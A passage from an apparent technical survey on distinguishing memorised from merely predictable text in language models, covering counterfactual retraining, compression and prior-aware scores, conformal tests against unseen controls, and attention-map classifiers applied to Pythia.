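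Near-duplicates are a much weaker explanation for number lists. One of the six sequences in the search was a table of contents that ran "1 Problem 1", "2 Problem 2" and so on, and one of its neighbours ran "1 Article 1", "2 Article 2". The two lists share few words apart from the numbers. A model could have stored the second list and swapped the word, but it could also have counted. If researchers treat every list within 20 edits as a copy, hardly any simple number list will qualify as unseen.

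The distance that Cooper and colleagues allow between copies can be large for legal quotations, because changing a few words leaves most of the stored text intact. For a number list, it must be small enough to distinguish a reformatted copy from a different list that follows the same rule.

Cooper and colleagues also object that, even without near-duplicates, successful completions of unseen text would not discredit extraction in general. Researchers can use such completions to measure how often a particular test gives a positive result for text the model cannot have memorised, and then account for this rate, as Cooper and colleagues do in their conformal test.

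### Interpreting the result

What researchers can conclude from a counterfactual test depends on how much they removed from the training data:

| Text removed | If the model does worse | If the model does equally well |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | It relied on that copy | Other copies, factual knowledge or a pattern were enough |
| All exact copies | It relied on the exact text | Near-duplicates, factual knowledge or a pattern were enough |
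| All near-duplicates too | It relied on stored content, unless the filter also removed the text that teaches the pattern | Factual knowledge or a pattern was enough |

If a model trained without the text does worse, that is good evidence that the original model learned something from the text. It does not show that the original model stored every token, because storing a single omission, such as the missing 28-74, can decide whether a model passes an exact completion test.

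A negative result supports reconstruction only if the researchers removed all close copies of the passage and the prompt determines the continuation. A well-known legal text might fail the first condition because other copies remain in the training data, and a list of presidents might fail the second because the model has to recall the names.

Even then, the result only shows what a model needs to produce the text, which may differ from what the original model did. A model that can count may still have used a stored copy of a number list. To find out, researchers have to examine the original model's internal computations.

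### The cost of training without a text

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch in eight days on a single H100 graphics processor, or one day on eight of them. Training computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so training the largest Pythia model, which has 12 billion parameters, would take about 540 days on one H100. Zhang and colleagues found that their ranking of texts became fairly stable with about 96 models. Training that many models of the largest Pythia size would take about 140 years on one H100.

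Researchers can reduce the compute needed per passage by testing many passages at once. Zhang and colleagues used the same 400 models for millions of documents, and Liu and colleagues deleted all their sequences together. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) combines several experiments in one training run of OLMo 2 1B. One repeats the exact-deletion test with 1,000 sequences that the model had memorised.

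Continuing from a checkpoint takes much less computation than training from scratch. Huang, Yang and Potts needed about 16 hours on one A100 processor to train the 2.8-billion-parameter model on a million short sequences. This method can show what a model learns from a new passage, but it cannot remove the effect of a passage the model saw before the checkpoint. For such passages, researchers can use a checkpoint from before the first exposure, provided they also check the earlier training data for near-duplicates.

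## Scores and thresholds that discount predictability

Training a second model without a passage takes a lot of computation, and outsiders can't do it if the developer keeps the training data secret. Several other methods take less computation and need only the finished model. Researchers measure the probability the model assigns to a passage and compare it with an estimate of how predictable the passage is anyway. The estimate can come from a file compressor, the same model with unrelated prompts, or similar text outside the training data.

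### Comparing perplexity with compressed size

Predictable text was already a problem in the first extraction study on GPT-2. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens from the largest GPT-2 model without a prompt. They sorted the samples by perplexity, expecting to find memorised text among those with the lowest values. They found some, including the complete MIT software licence, but also many false positives. Most of these repeated a phrase over and over, as in "I love you. I love you". Induction heads, which researchers described two years later, would explain why the model predicted such repetition easily. GPT-2 also tended to write out the numbers from 1 to 100, which the researchers called trivial memorisation.

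To filter out such samples, Carlini and colleagues compressed each one with zlib, a common compression program. It replaces a string that occurred shortly before with a brief reference to the earlier copy, and gives frequent characters short codes. They then ranked the samples by this ratio:

score = ln(perplexity) / compressed size in bits

A low score means that the model found the text easy to predict although zlib could not compress it much. The following invented values for samples of 256 tokens show the effect:

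| Sample | ln(perplexity) | Compressed size | Score × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News article the model has not stored | 2.5 | 4,500 bits | 0.56 |
| Repeated phrase | 0.1 | 300 bits | 0.33 |
| Rising numbers | 0.1 | 2,000 bits | 0.05 |
| Stored licence | 0.1 | 4,500 bits | 0.02 |

Perplexity alone does not distinguish the last three samples. The ratio separates the repeated phrase from the licence, because zlib compresses the phrase to very few bits.

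Compression works less well for the rising numbers. When zlib reaches "183", it can refer back to the "18" in "182", but it can't count, so it has to encode the last digit separately. A language model that can count can easily predict the whole number. The list therefore gets a score close to that of the stored licence. Carlini and colleagues report that compression identifies many cases of both repetition and trivial memorisation, but it should catch repeating templates much more reliably than incrementing ones.

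The zlib filter improved the search. The researchers inspected 100 samples for each method and, with OpenAI's help, confirmed their findings against GPT-2's training data. Sorting by perplexity gave 9 memorised samples, and sorting by the zlib ratio gave 59. When they prompted the model with a few words of web text, the figures were 39 and 67. These checks showed that the text was in the training data but did not show that the model had stored it. Of the 604 samples they verified across all methods, 10 were lists of numbers, such as dates and sequences.

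Carlini and colleagues also used smaller versions of GPT-2 in place of zlib, since a smaller model should have stored less. With the smallest version, they found 41 memorised samples without a prompt and 58 with one. They found more with zlib, but the smallest model's samples included 13 with random-looking strings such as identifiers, while the zlib ratio found only one such sample.

A small model may also be a better baseline for counting. Since even the smallest Pythia model reconstructed many templates, comparing it with the largest would discount many number lists. It would also discount some recitation, because small models store the most frequent passages too.

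### Comparing the real prefix with random ones

In the method from *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, the baseline is the same model with other prompts. The researchers start from Bayes' rule for a prefix p and a suffix s:

P(s | p) = P(p | s) · P(s) / P(p)

The probability on the left can be high simply because P(s) is high, meaning that the suffix is common after all sorts of text. Their example is "The murder was committed by", followed by "John Doe". A model might produce this name because it is a common placeholder, even if the full sentence also occurs in the training data. They therefore count a sequence as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

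P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

The threshold m requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the suffix s after its real prefix. The threshold n requires s to be much more probable after that prefix than it is in general, as measured by the ratio of the two probabilities. The researchers estimate the general probability, P(s), by averaging the probability of s after each of 5,000 random prefixes from the training data. For each model, they set n to the average ratio for stock phrases such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", split into two halves.

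They tested the ratio against counterfactual memorisation, using models with 124 million parameters trained on Wikipedia text. They chose 50 pairs of a prefix and a name, and for each pair they trained another model without it. The names ranged from "United States of America", which occurred about 500 times, to "Starlicide", which occurred once. The two measures correlated at 0.71. In a second experiment, both measures rose as exact copies replaced loose near-duplicates in the training data.

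The researchers then applied the ratio to Llama and OPT, two families of models with up to 13 billion parameters. In the largest models, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The 90% figure is for four-token suffixes that named people, places or organisations. Among 1,000 passages that each occur only once in the Pile, about 40% of the apparently memorised ones failed. The share that passed generally fell as models got larger.

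The percentages for long text are based on few sequences. When the researchers varied n for 50-token suffixes across the OPT models, only 4 to 29 sequences passed.

The metric can give templated text a high score even if the model hasn't memorized it. Suppose a model is given the first half of the list of numbers from 181 to 202 and assigns the second half a probability of 0.9. After a random web page, it would hardly ever start writing "192 193 194", so P(s) might be 1 in 100 million. The ratio would then be 90 million, although a model can produce the list by counting. By Bayes' rule, the ratio also measures how much more likely the first half becomes given the second, and it is high because the first half is easy to guess from the second.

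The paper does not discuss number lists. Its metric is meant to exclude suffixes that are common everywhere. The second half of a number list is rare in general, so the metric may not exclude it, even though it follows from its prefix. The same list would score close to zero in a counterfactual test. The two measures can therefore give opposite results for templates, even though they correlated for the 50 names.

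It is also unclear how high a list would score. The printed scores for 50-token suffixes range from 1.48 to 10.32, and one of the lowest belongs to a passage from a novel. If 1.48 is a plain ratio, the model was about two thirds as likely to write the novel's next 50 tokens after a random document as after the preceding lines. That is hard to believe, so the scores may be averages per token, although the paper describes no such step. A list would then score low, because only its first few numbers are unlikely after a random prefix, and the model can continue from those by counting. A ratio of 90 million over 50 tokens is a geometric mean of 1.44 per token, just below the lowest printed score.

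One high-scoring sample is a log of online posts with some features of a template. Labels such as "uid", "parent" and "date" recur in every entry with different values. A model could copy the labels from the prefix, but it could not derive the random-looking identifiers. The score does not show which of these parts the real prefix made more probable.

A model may have stored the suffix even when the ratio is low. If it has stored a famous speech well enough to begin it in many contexts, that storage raises P(s) and lowers the ratio. The researchers observe a related effect in their Wikipedia experiment, where greater exposure seems to raise both probabilities and so lower the ratio. They also note that n does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate, the share of non-memorised sequences that the test wrongly labels as memorised.

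### A threshold from text outside the training data

The test that Cooper and colleagues propose does control the false-positive rate. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that derives guarantees from the ranking of scores. The earlier test of GPT-2 on a corpus it had not trained on was an informal version of the same idea. The conformal test turns such a comparison into a rule for single passages:

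1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test, and a scoring method, such as the probability of the suffix after its prefix.
2. Collect N controls. These are passages of the same kind that were not in the training data.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate α before looking at any scores.
4. Score the controls and sort them from highest to lowest.
5. Calculate K = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and use the K-th highest control score as the threshold.
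6. Score the candidates in the same way, and claim memorisation only for those above the threshold. A tie is not enough.

The same rule can be written as a p-value for a candidate s:

p̂(s) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

Researchers claim memorisation if p̂(s) is at most α. Suppose they have 19 controls and accept a false-positive rate of 10%. K is then ⌊0.1 × 20⌋ = 2. If the three highest control scores are 0.30, 0.08 and 0.05, the threshold is 0.08, and three candidates might come out as follows:

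| Candidate's score | Controls at least as high | p-value | Memorisation claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.12 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 | No |

The guarantee holds because, if a candidate is just another non-member of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Its chance of being in the top two is therefore 2/20, or 10%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

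The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 19 controls, no p-value can be below 1/20, so a test at the 1% level would never lead to a claim. That level requires at least 99. With the 5,000 controls that Cooper and colleagues used and a target of 0.1%, K is 5 and the exact guarantee is 5/5,001.

This figure is an average over all the sets of controls that researchers might have drawn. A set that happens to contain unusually predictable passages may produce a higher threshold than another set would. Cooper and colleagues calculate that, if the controls are drawn independently, the true false-positive rate would lie between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of sets.

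Anything that makes members and non-members equally easy to reproduce also raises the threshold. For example, when prompts tell the model to repeat a passage, the test correctly gives no evidence of memorisation.

### The effect of suffix length

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to Wikipedia articles and OLMo 2 32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. They drew 5,000 passages from articles dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ended, and 5,000 controls from articles dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens. With greedy decoding, the results were:

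| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members completed exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Floor as a share of the member rate | 24% | 5% |

The false-positive floor, the rate that the controls can certify, is the number of controls the model completed plus one, divided by 5,001. For short suffixes, the model completed 91 controls, which puts the floor at about 1.84%. Predictability can therefore account for about a quarter of the 7.54% completion rate on training passages, all of which a study that tested only those passages would have attributed to memorisation. The comparison does not identify which completed passages make up that quarter.

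The 0.04% floor for 50-token suffixes comes from a single completed control. That control later turned out to contain text from before 2024, so even this floor is probably too high.

Length helps because the probability of a suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives each token of ordinary prose a probability of 0.7, the probability of a 10-token suffix is about 3%, and that of a 50-token suffix is about 2 in 100 million. If it gives each token of a number list a probability of 0.99, the figures are 90% and 61%. A longer suffix therefore excludes predictable prose much better than it excludes templates. Pythia's 32-token test has the same limitation, since number lists can pass it easily.

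Greedy decoding only gives a yes-or-no result, so Cooper and colleagues also calculated the probability that the model would generate each suffix if it sampled from the 40 most probable tokens at every step. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%, they had to set the threshold at 0.95 for 10-token suffixes. For 50-token suffixes, a threshold of 0.0000089 was enough, because unseen text almost never scored that high.

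They then subtracted the certified false-positive rate from the share of members above the threshold. The difference, which they call the calibrated memorisation rate, was 1.06% for 10-token suffixes and 2.64% for 50-token suffixes. Short suffixes had produced ten times as many exact completions, yet they provided less evidence of memorisation. (Such a baseline has its own cost when researchers estimate it from a few texts, since its error adds noise to the result, as Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, warns about a similar subtraction.)

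The 2.64% is also more than three times the 0.74% that the model completed with greedy decoding. Many passages were far more probable than comparable unseen text, even though greedy decoding did not reproduce all 50 tokens.

Cooper and colleagues tried every suffix length from 1 to 50 tokens with two scoring methods. When they scored by greedy decoding, the gap between members and controls was largest at about three tokens, but the certified false-positive rate at that length was about 22%. When they scored by probability and fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, the share of members above the threshold instead rose from about 0.5% at one token to 2.7% at 50. A large gap between raw completion rates can therefore be a poor guide to how many passages researchers can confidently call memorised.

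### Testing a whole book

A single book has no population of passages from which to draw a random sample. Cooper and colleagues instead scored overlapping windows throughout the text and compared the scores with those from a later book by the same author. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on four books in its training data. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which Suzanne Collins published after the training data ended. They removed older material that the controls quoted, such as lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and used the highest remaining control score as the threshold.

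These thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. Text above the threshold covered 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one window exceeded the threshold. These results have no certified false-positive rate because overlapping windows from one control book are not independent draws.

Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of appearing at least once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts per second. Within 100,000 attempts, the model could reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose reserving the term "extractable memorisation" for text that exceeds the threshold and that a model can produce within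 a realistic number of attempts.

### What the guarantee depends on

The conformal guarantee requires the controls to be true non-members. The dispute about near-duplicates includes whether close variants of training text qualify, and Cooper and colleagues exclude them. If some controls were in the training data, the test becomes too cautious. A manual check of the Wikipedia controls found that 12 of 5,000 passages contained older text, and most of these were near the top of the ranking. At the strictest possible threshold, removing the 12 passages raised the calibrated memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

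The scores must also be exchangeable, meaning that a candidate that was not in the training data is as likely as any control to take each place in the ranking. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates for some reason other than their absence from the training data, the threshold is too low and the actual false-positive rate may exceed the certified one.

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) object to controls from after the training cutoff because such texts describe new events and differ systematically from older ones. They mainly criticize using such tests to prove that a company trained on someone's data, but the problem also affects the Wikipedia experiment. OLMo 2 could have learned about the events of 2022 from many sources, but it had no training data on the events of 2024. It might therefore continue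 the older articles more accurately even if it had stored none of their wording. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that perfect matching is rarely possible and ask researchers to report how they chose their controls.

Exchangeability holds by design if someone picks the tested text at random. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to an article before publication. If a model has not seen the article, the real number should be no more probable than any other. The chance that it ranks among the top 1,000 of the billion possible numbers is at most one in a million. This method only works for text that someone prepared in advance, and random digits are unpredictable, unlike templated text.

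Another objection from Zhang and colleagues applies to number lists. They describe a hypothetical model that has a 50% chance of perfectly predicting one particular passage it wasn't trained on, but predicts all other unseen passages badly. Using the other passages as controls would suggest a false positive rate of zero, although the rate for this passage is 50%. A number list among ordinary articles is a realistic version of this case, because a model trained without the list would probably still complete it every time, and prose controls would not reveal this.

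The few templates that a random sample of controls may contain do not solve the problem. Suppose that 5 of 5,000 controls are number lists that the model completes with near certainty, and that researchers accept a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then the 50th-highest control score. The five lists score far above it, as would any other simple list. The test would therefore wrongly label almost every unseen list as memorised, even though its false-positive rate for unseen text as a whole would still be 1%. To test a template, researchers need controls that are also templates.

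The number of candidates also matters. If researchers test 5,000 non-members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they should expect about five false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that using a standard correction to limit the chance of even one false claim to 0.1% would require about five million controls.

As with a failed completion, a score below the threshold is not evidence against memorisation. With templates as controls, even a number list that the model has stored would usually score below it, because the model can complete the controls just as easily.

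## What attention patterns show about guessed and recalled text

Probabilities alone do not show whether a model continued a number list by counting or by recalling a stored copy. Attention is an obvious place to look, because only attention heads move information from the prefix to later positions in a transformer. If a model copies a suffix from its own prompt, some head has to attend to the earlier text.

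Dentan and colleagues examined whether Pythia's attention differs between recitation, reconstruction and recollection. They found that attention separates predictable text from other memorised text fairly well, and proposed replacing the three classes with two, Guess and Recall.

### Attention maps as images

For a sample of 64 tokens, each attention head produces a 64 × 64 grid of values. Each row shows how one position divides its attention among itself and the earlier positions. When the grid is plotted as an image, line breaks appear as vertical bars because later tokens attend strongly to them, and repetition appears as diagonal lines. For example, the list "28-63, 28-64, 28-65" repeats its layout every four tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous match, which is always three places back in this list, so its attention forms a line three steps below the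 main diagonal.

Dentan and colleagues classified these images with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect small visual patterns wherever they occur in an image. Pythia 12B has 36 layers with 40 heads each, and each head produces one grid, for a total of 1,440 grids per sample. The researchers merged each layer's grids into one by taking either the highest or the average value at every point, so a CNN received 36 images per sample.

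The researchers trained the CNNs on 4,000 samples per class and tested them on 2,000. They repeated this with eight CNN configurations and three sizes of Pythia (2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters), and scored each CNN after one, two and three passes through its training data. This gives 144,000 predictions per class, but they come from at most 6,000 different samples. They kept the training short to find differences obvious enough for a small network to learn quickly.

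### The candidate classes

The researchers compared 54 ways of sorting the samples. All of them have a class for non-memorised text, and they divide the memorised text using two kinds of question:

- Does the sample have more than 5, 50 or 1,000 duplicates?
- Is it a template, is it source code, or does it meet the broader Guess rule?

Half of the schemes use one question of each kind, which gives four classes. The other half have three classes and use either a single question or two joined with "or". The researchers ranked the schemes by the lowest F1 score of any class, so one poorly recognised class is enough to rank a scheme low.

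A memorised sample counts as Guess if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is a repeating or incrementing template under Prashanth and colleagues' rule.
- The ROUGE-L score between its prefix and suffix is at least 0.5.
- The ROUGE-3 score between them is at least 0.5.

All other memorised samples count as Recall. The number of duplicates does not affect the category, so a list that occurs 10,000 times in the training data can still count as Guess.

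ROUGE measures how many words two texts share. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE-3 uses runs of three consecutive words. In both cases, the score is

F1 = 2 × shared items / (items in the prefix + items in the suffix)

For example, the Kubernetes build file that the template rule misses easily qualifies as Guess, despite its unpredictable package name. If the suffix starts after "coordination:" and punctuation separates words, the prefix and suffix have 12 words each. Ten of them match in order: go, default, library, staging, src, k8s, io, client, go, informers. ROUGE-L is therefore 20/24, or 0.83. Eight of the ten three-word runs also match, so ROUGE-3 is 0.8.

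The list of the tribes of Israel would probably also be reclassified from recitation to "Guess", since only the names change. A suffix counts as "Guess" if about half of it overlaps with the prefix, so the label is slightly misleading for samples like these, where the model must have learned the names.

### How well the schemes matched the attention maps

These are the results for seven of the schemes, all of which also include the non-memorised class:

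| How the scheme divides memorised text | Lowest F1 | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recitation, reconstruction, recollection | 64.7% | 79.6% |
| At most 50 duplicates, then code, then the rest | 72.8% | 77.9% |
| Guess, then more than 5 duplicates, then the rest | 69.1% | 79.5% |
| Guess and the rest | 89.0% | 89.9% |
| Templates and the rest | 87.7% | 90.7% |
| More than 5 duplicates and the rest | 80.8% | 85.1% |
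| Code and the rest | 75.6% | 81.3% |

Three-class schemes have an advantage because random guessing is right a third of the time with three classes and a quarter of the time with four. Dentan and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the scores so that random guessing gives 0% and perfect classification gives 100%. The Guess scheme then scores 83.6% and the best four-class scheme 63.7%. By the same formula, the original classes score about 53%.

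The Guess rule has only a small advantage over the simple template rule. The template rule has the higher mean F1, and its lowest F1 is only 1.3 points lower. In the extended version by Dentan and colleagues, this gap is 1.7 points for Pythia 12B and 0.3 points for Pythia 2.8B. Two reported results for the identical Guess rule also differ by 0.2 points. The evidence for separating predictable text is therefore much stronger than the evidence for using the Guess rule to define it.

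The CNNs' mistakes under the original scheme show where it fails. The rows give the actual class and the columns the predicted one:

| | Non-memorised | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-memorised | 84.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 12.9% |
| Recitation | 1.9% | 76.9% | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| Reconstruction | 0.1% | 0.2% | 90.0% | 9.7% |
| Recollection | 6.2% | 9.5% | 17.6% | 66.7% |

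The CNNs recognise reconstruction most easily and almost never mistake it for recitation. They do worst on recollection, which they most often mistake for reconstruction. This fits the earlier finding that the recollection class contains many templates that the original rule missed.

### Whether duplicate count matters

Dentan and colleagues conclude that duplication does not trigger a distinct memorisation mechanism. They also write that attention weights do not differ meaningfully between a software licence with 1,000 copies and a random canary, an artificial string that researchers insert into training data. However, all their samples come from the Pile, and they did not test any inserted canaries.

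Their own figures also suggest that the attention maps contain some information about duplicates. The CNNs recognise about 89% of Recall samples. If they could not tell many copies from few at all, splitting this class in two by number of duplicates would give each half an F1 of roughly 46%. In the extended results, the lowest F1 after such a split is higher, at 69.1% with a threshold of 5 duplicates, 64.5% with 50 and 61.5% with 1,000.

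This doesn't show that Pythia uses a different mechanism for frequent text. Passages with thousands of copies are often licences, web page boilerplate or code comments, and their layout may differ from that of rarer passages. The CNNs could have learned to recognise the layout. Similarly, the 80.8% for the scheme based on duplicates alone may partly reflect that templates are more common among samples with few copies.

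The results support treating predictable text as a separate class before looking at duplicates. They give little reason to expect a sharp boundary at 5 copies or at any other count tested. They can't show whether repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a passage, because all the samples in the memorised classes had already passed the completion test.

### Lower layers for guessed text, last layers for recalled text

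To find out which parts of the images the CNNs relied on, Dentan and colleagues used guided backpropagation. This method calculates which input values could raise the score of a given class. For a sample whose true class is t, they subtracted the average result for the other classes:

C = B(t) − average of B(u) over all other classes u

B(t) is the result of guided backpropagation for class t. The subtraction removes features that all classes share, such as each token's attention to itself. The researchers set negative values of C to zero, scaled the rest by the sample's highest value, and multiplied the results by the actual attention weights. They then took the highest value across heads and averaged over samples and CNNs.

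The resulting maps for Pythia 12B differ between the classes:

| Class | Most informative layers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | Lower layers, with a peak at layer 6 | Diagonal segments that link later tokens to the prefix |
| Recall | Last layers, with a peak at layer 36 | Attention to the few tokens just before the current one |
| Non-memorised | Intermediate layers | No single pattern reported |

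The Guess pattern is what one would expect if Pythia copies from the prefix. For Recall, the researchers suggest that parts of the prefix trigger a few stored tokens and the last layers fill the gaps using nearby words. This agrees with Huang, Yang and Potts, who found that much of a memorised passage depends on general language abilities. However, the maps only show that short-range attention helps the CNNs recognise recalled text. Tokens in a common phrase also attend strongly to each other, so the Recall pattern could partly come from stock phrases in licences and similar documents.

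### Earlier studies that mixed guessed and recalled text

Dentan and colleagues use their results to explain why two earlier studies seem to disagree about where memorisation happens.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found signs of memorisation in the lower layers of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each of 13,450 paragraphs, and it reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 of them. They compared these with 12,422 paragraphs where the model made a mistake within the first 11 tokens of its completion. They report that the memorised paragraphs had larger gradients in the lower layers, although one figure caption gives the opposite direction. One attention head in layer 1 stood out because it attended mostly to rare words such as "Washington" and "Subscribe".

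The localisation also helped Stoehr and colleagues remove memorised text. When they changed only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, the model forgot more of the memorised paragraphs than when they changed all the weights, and its output on other text changed less. Changing a random 0.1% did not work.

Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples in this dataset are code. They argue that the lower layers stood out because code has a regular syntax that helps the model predict the suffix from the prefix. Their explanation is plausible, but code is not the same as guessable text. In their benchmark, a scheme that separates code from other memorised text scores 75.6%, far below the 89.0% for Guess.

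The head in layer 1 also attends to rare words, which could help the model identify a particular stored passage, and doesn't behave like a head that copies repeated text. In one example, Stoehr and colleagues replaced the word "email" about 20 tokens before the suffix, and the number of correct tokens before the first error fell by 45. The word seems more like a retrieval cue than part of a template. Testing this explanation properly would require applying the Guess rule to the 442 paragraphs and comparing the gradients of the two groups.

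A later study of the same model, *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, shows how predictable text can enter an experiment even without code. It uses 4,047 memorised Wikipedia passages, and the printed examples are largely short biographies of athletes. In one task, the researchers looked for the connections that keep the model on a memorised text after it has started. One prompt ends with "is a Pakistani field", and the memorised next word is "hockey", which any fluent model could supply without having stored this biography. The contrasting prompt ends with "politician", after which the model writes "who".

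The researchers found that 14 connections, or 0.04% of the total, were enough to account for the difference, but they were sceptical of such a small number. Since the paired prompts differ only in their last token, these connections may mainly transmit the identity of that token. The researchers also looked for connections that determine whether the model starts a memorised text, and found 141. Disrupting these reduced the model's accuracy on the next memorised token from 97% to 12%. The researchers contrast this with the finding by Stoehr and colleagues that memorised text is comparatively hard to disrupt, and suggest that a fragile trigger may activate more widely distributed storage. Differences between the two sets of texts could also explain some of the contrast.

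In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) disabled attention in one layer at a time by making every token attend only to itself, while the rest of the layer continued to work. They tested four Pythia and two GPT-Neo models on 15,000 memorised samples per family. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, disabling attention in one of the last layers, roughly from the 18th to the 24th, greatly reduced exact reproduction but hardly affected general benchmark scores.

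Dentan and colleagues see this as support for their own maps, in which the last layers matter for recalled text and the intermediate layers for non-memorised text. But exact reproduction is a much stricter test than most benchmarks. If disabling a layer left the model with a 95% chance of getting each token right, it would reproduce a full 32-token suffix only 19% of the time. A slight general loss of precision could therefore look like a large loss of memorised text. Menta and colleagues also measured the share of correct tokens, which is less strict, but they did not separate guessed from recalled samples.

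The choice of samples may matter too. The samples were text that nearly all sizes of a model family could reproduce, which probably favours templates and passages with many copies over rare ones. If disabling the last layers also stops a model from continuing number lists it has never seen, the effect is not specific to stored text.

### What the classifier may have detected

The high score for Guess may mean only that the CNNs detect repetition, not that Pythia guesses these samples. The ROUGE conditions select text whose suffix repeats words from its prefix, and induction heads attend to earlier copies in any repeated text, even when the tokens are random. If Pythia had memorised a repetitive table well enough to produce the right suffix without copying, its induction heads would still show the same diagonal attention patterns. To separate these explanations, researchers need predictable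 text that the model never saw in training and repetitive text that it fails to complete.

Attention weights also do not show what information a head transfers. A head can attend strongly to a token and add almost nothing to the result. In a plain counting list where every number is a single token, a model could predict the next number from the current token without attending to earlier ones. The attention would then fall on the main diagonal of the attention map, which is bright in every kind of text.

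Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that they ignored the feed-forward blocks (MLPs), which can store information and also contribute to counting. A model could therefore produce similar attention maps for two samples while using an MLP to look up a stored continuation in one and to calculate the next number in the other.

Merging the heads hides further differences. If layer 20 used one head for recitation and another for recollection, and both produced similar patterns, the combined image would be the same for both. Because the merge takes the highest value across 40 heads, a single strong head can also hide weaker ones.

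The CNNs' difficulty with recollection therefore does not prove that recollection shares a mechanism with recitation or reconstruction. A larger classifier with more training, or one that also received the output of each head and MLP, might distinguish recollection from the other two. Successful classification would not prove that the mechanisms differ either, because the texts themselves differ. Dentan and colleagues describe their localisation as indirect and suggest disabling attention separately for each class, which would test whether Pythia depends on the attention patterns that the CNNs use.

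### Evidence from other model families

Dentan and colleagues tested only Pythia models. The Guess scheme ranked first at all three sizes, but these models share the same training data and a similar architecture.

Chen and colleagues did not repeat the CNN test, but their 2026 comparison of six model families includes a more direct one. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer, and recorded how much of the memorised sequence the model still generated. (Their printed formula gives a higher score when more tokens stay the same, yet the text treats a high score as a sign of importance. One of the two is presumably a mistake.)

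In Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B, the heads that mattered across many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers, though OLMo 2 also had some in later layers. The distribution was similar across Pythia sizes but differed between model families, so the peaks at layers 6 and 36 may not have direct equivalents in other models.

The important heads also depended on the type of text. Chen and colleagues compared the top 20% of heads for pairs of samples and domains, measuring overlap as the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set. In Pythia 12B, the average overlap was 67.6% for two samples from the same domain and 15.0% for two different domains, just above the 11.1% expected by chance. Averaging over code, legal texts and prose may therefore produce results that fit none of them well.

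In another experiment, Chen and colleagues converted the vectors in each layer into token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. The probability of the next token rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and non-memorised text, though it reached a higher level for memorised text. Late layers therefore help produce the output in general. They could still process recalled text differently, but a strong effect in the last layers is not enough to show that the model stored a passage.

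## Building predictable control sequences that were never memorised

Studies of memorisation usually compare passages that a model reproduces with passages that it doesn't. Researchers may train a probe (a small classifier that reads the network's internal activations) to tell the two groups apart, or switch off parts of the network and check which group's predictions get worse. But the groups differ in predictability as well as in whether the model memorised them. Every token of a reproduced suffix was the model's top prediction, while each suffix in the other group has at least one token that was not.

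In the Pythia 1B sample from *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, the average losses of memorised and control passages were almost two standard deviations apart by step 40,000. If the losses in each group are normally distributed with the same spread, a gap of two standard deviations lets a single cut-off sort 84% of the passages correctly. A probe could therefore reach high accuracy by detecting how confidently the model predicts a passage, even if it can't detect whether the model stored that passage.

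*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) shows that probes can learn to detect either memorised text or repetition with almost 100% accuracy. For both, the researchers looked for activations that separate two groups of text and ranked them by Cohen's d, the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. Models reproduce repetitive text easily, so these results do not show that the two kinds of probe rely on different things. Running the memorisation probe on repetitive text that the model has never seen would test this directly.

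Such a check needs controls that the model predicts as easily as memorised text but can't have stored. These can't come from the training data. Suppose a researcher collects number lists from the Pile. A list that Pythia completes exactly is 32-extractable and already counts as memorised, while a list that it fails to complete isn't a fair comparison for text that it does complete. Pythia's reconstructed sequences are unsuitable too, because the model could have stored any of them. A strict predictable control must therefore be a non-member that the model completes exactly.

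### Three questions about a sequence

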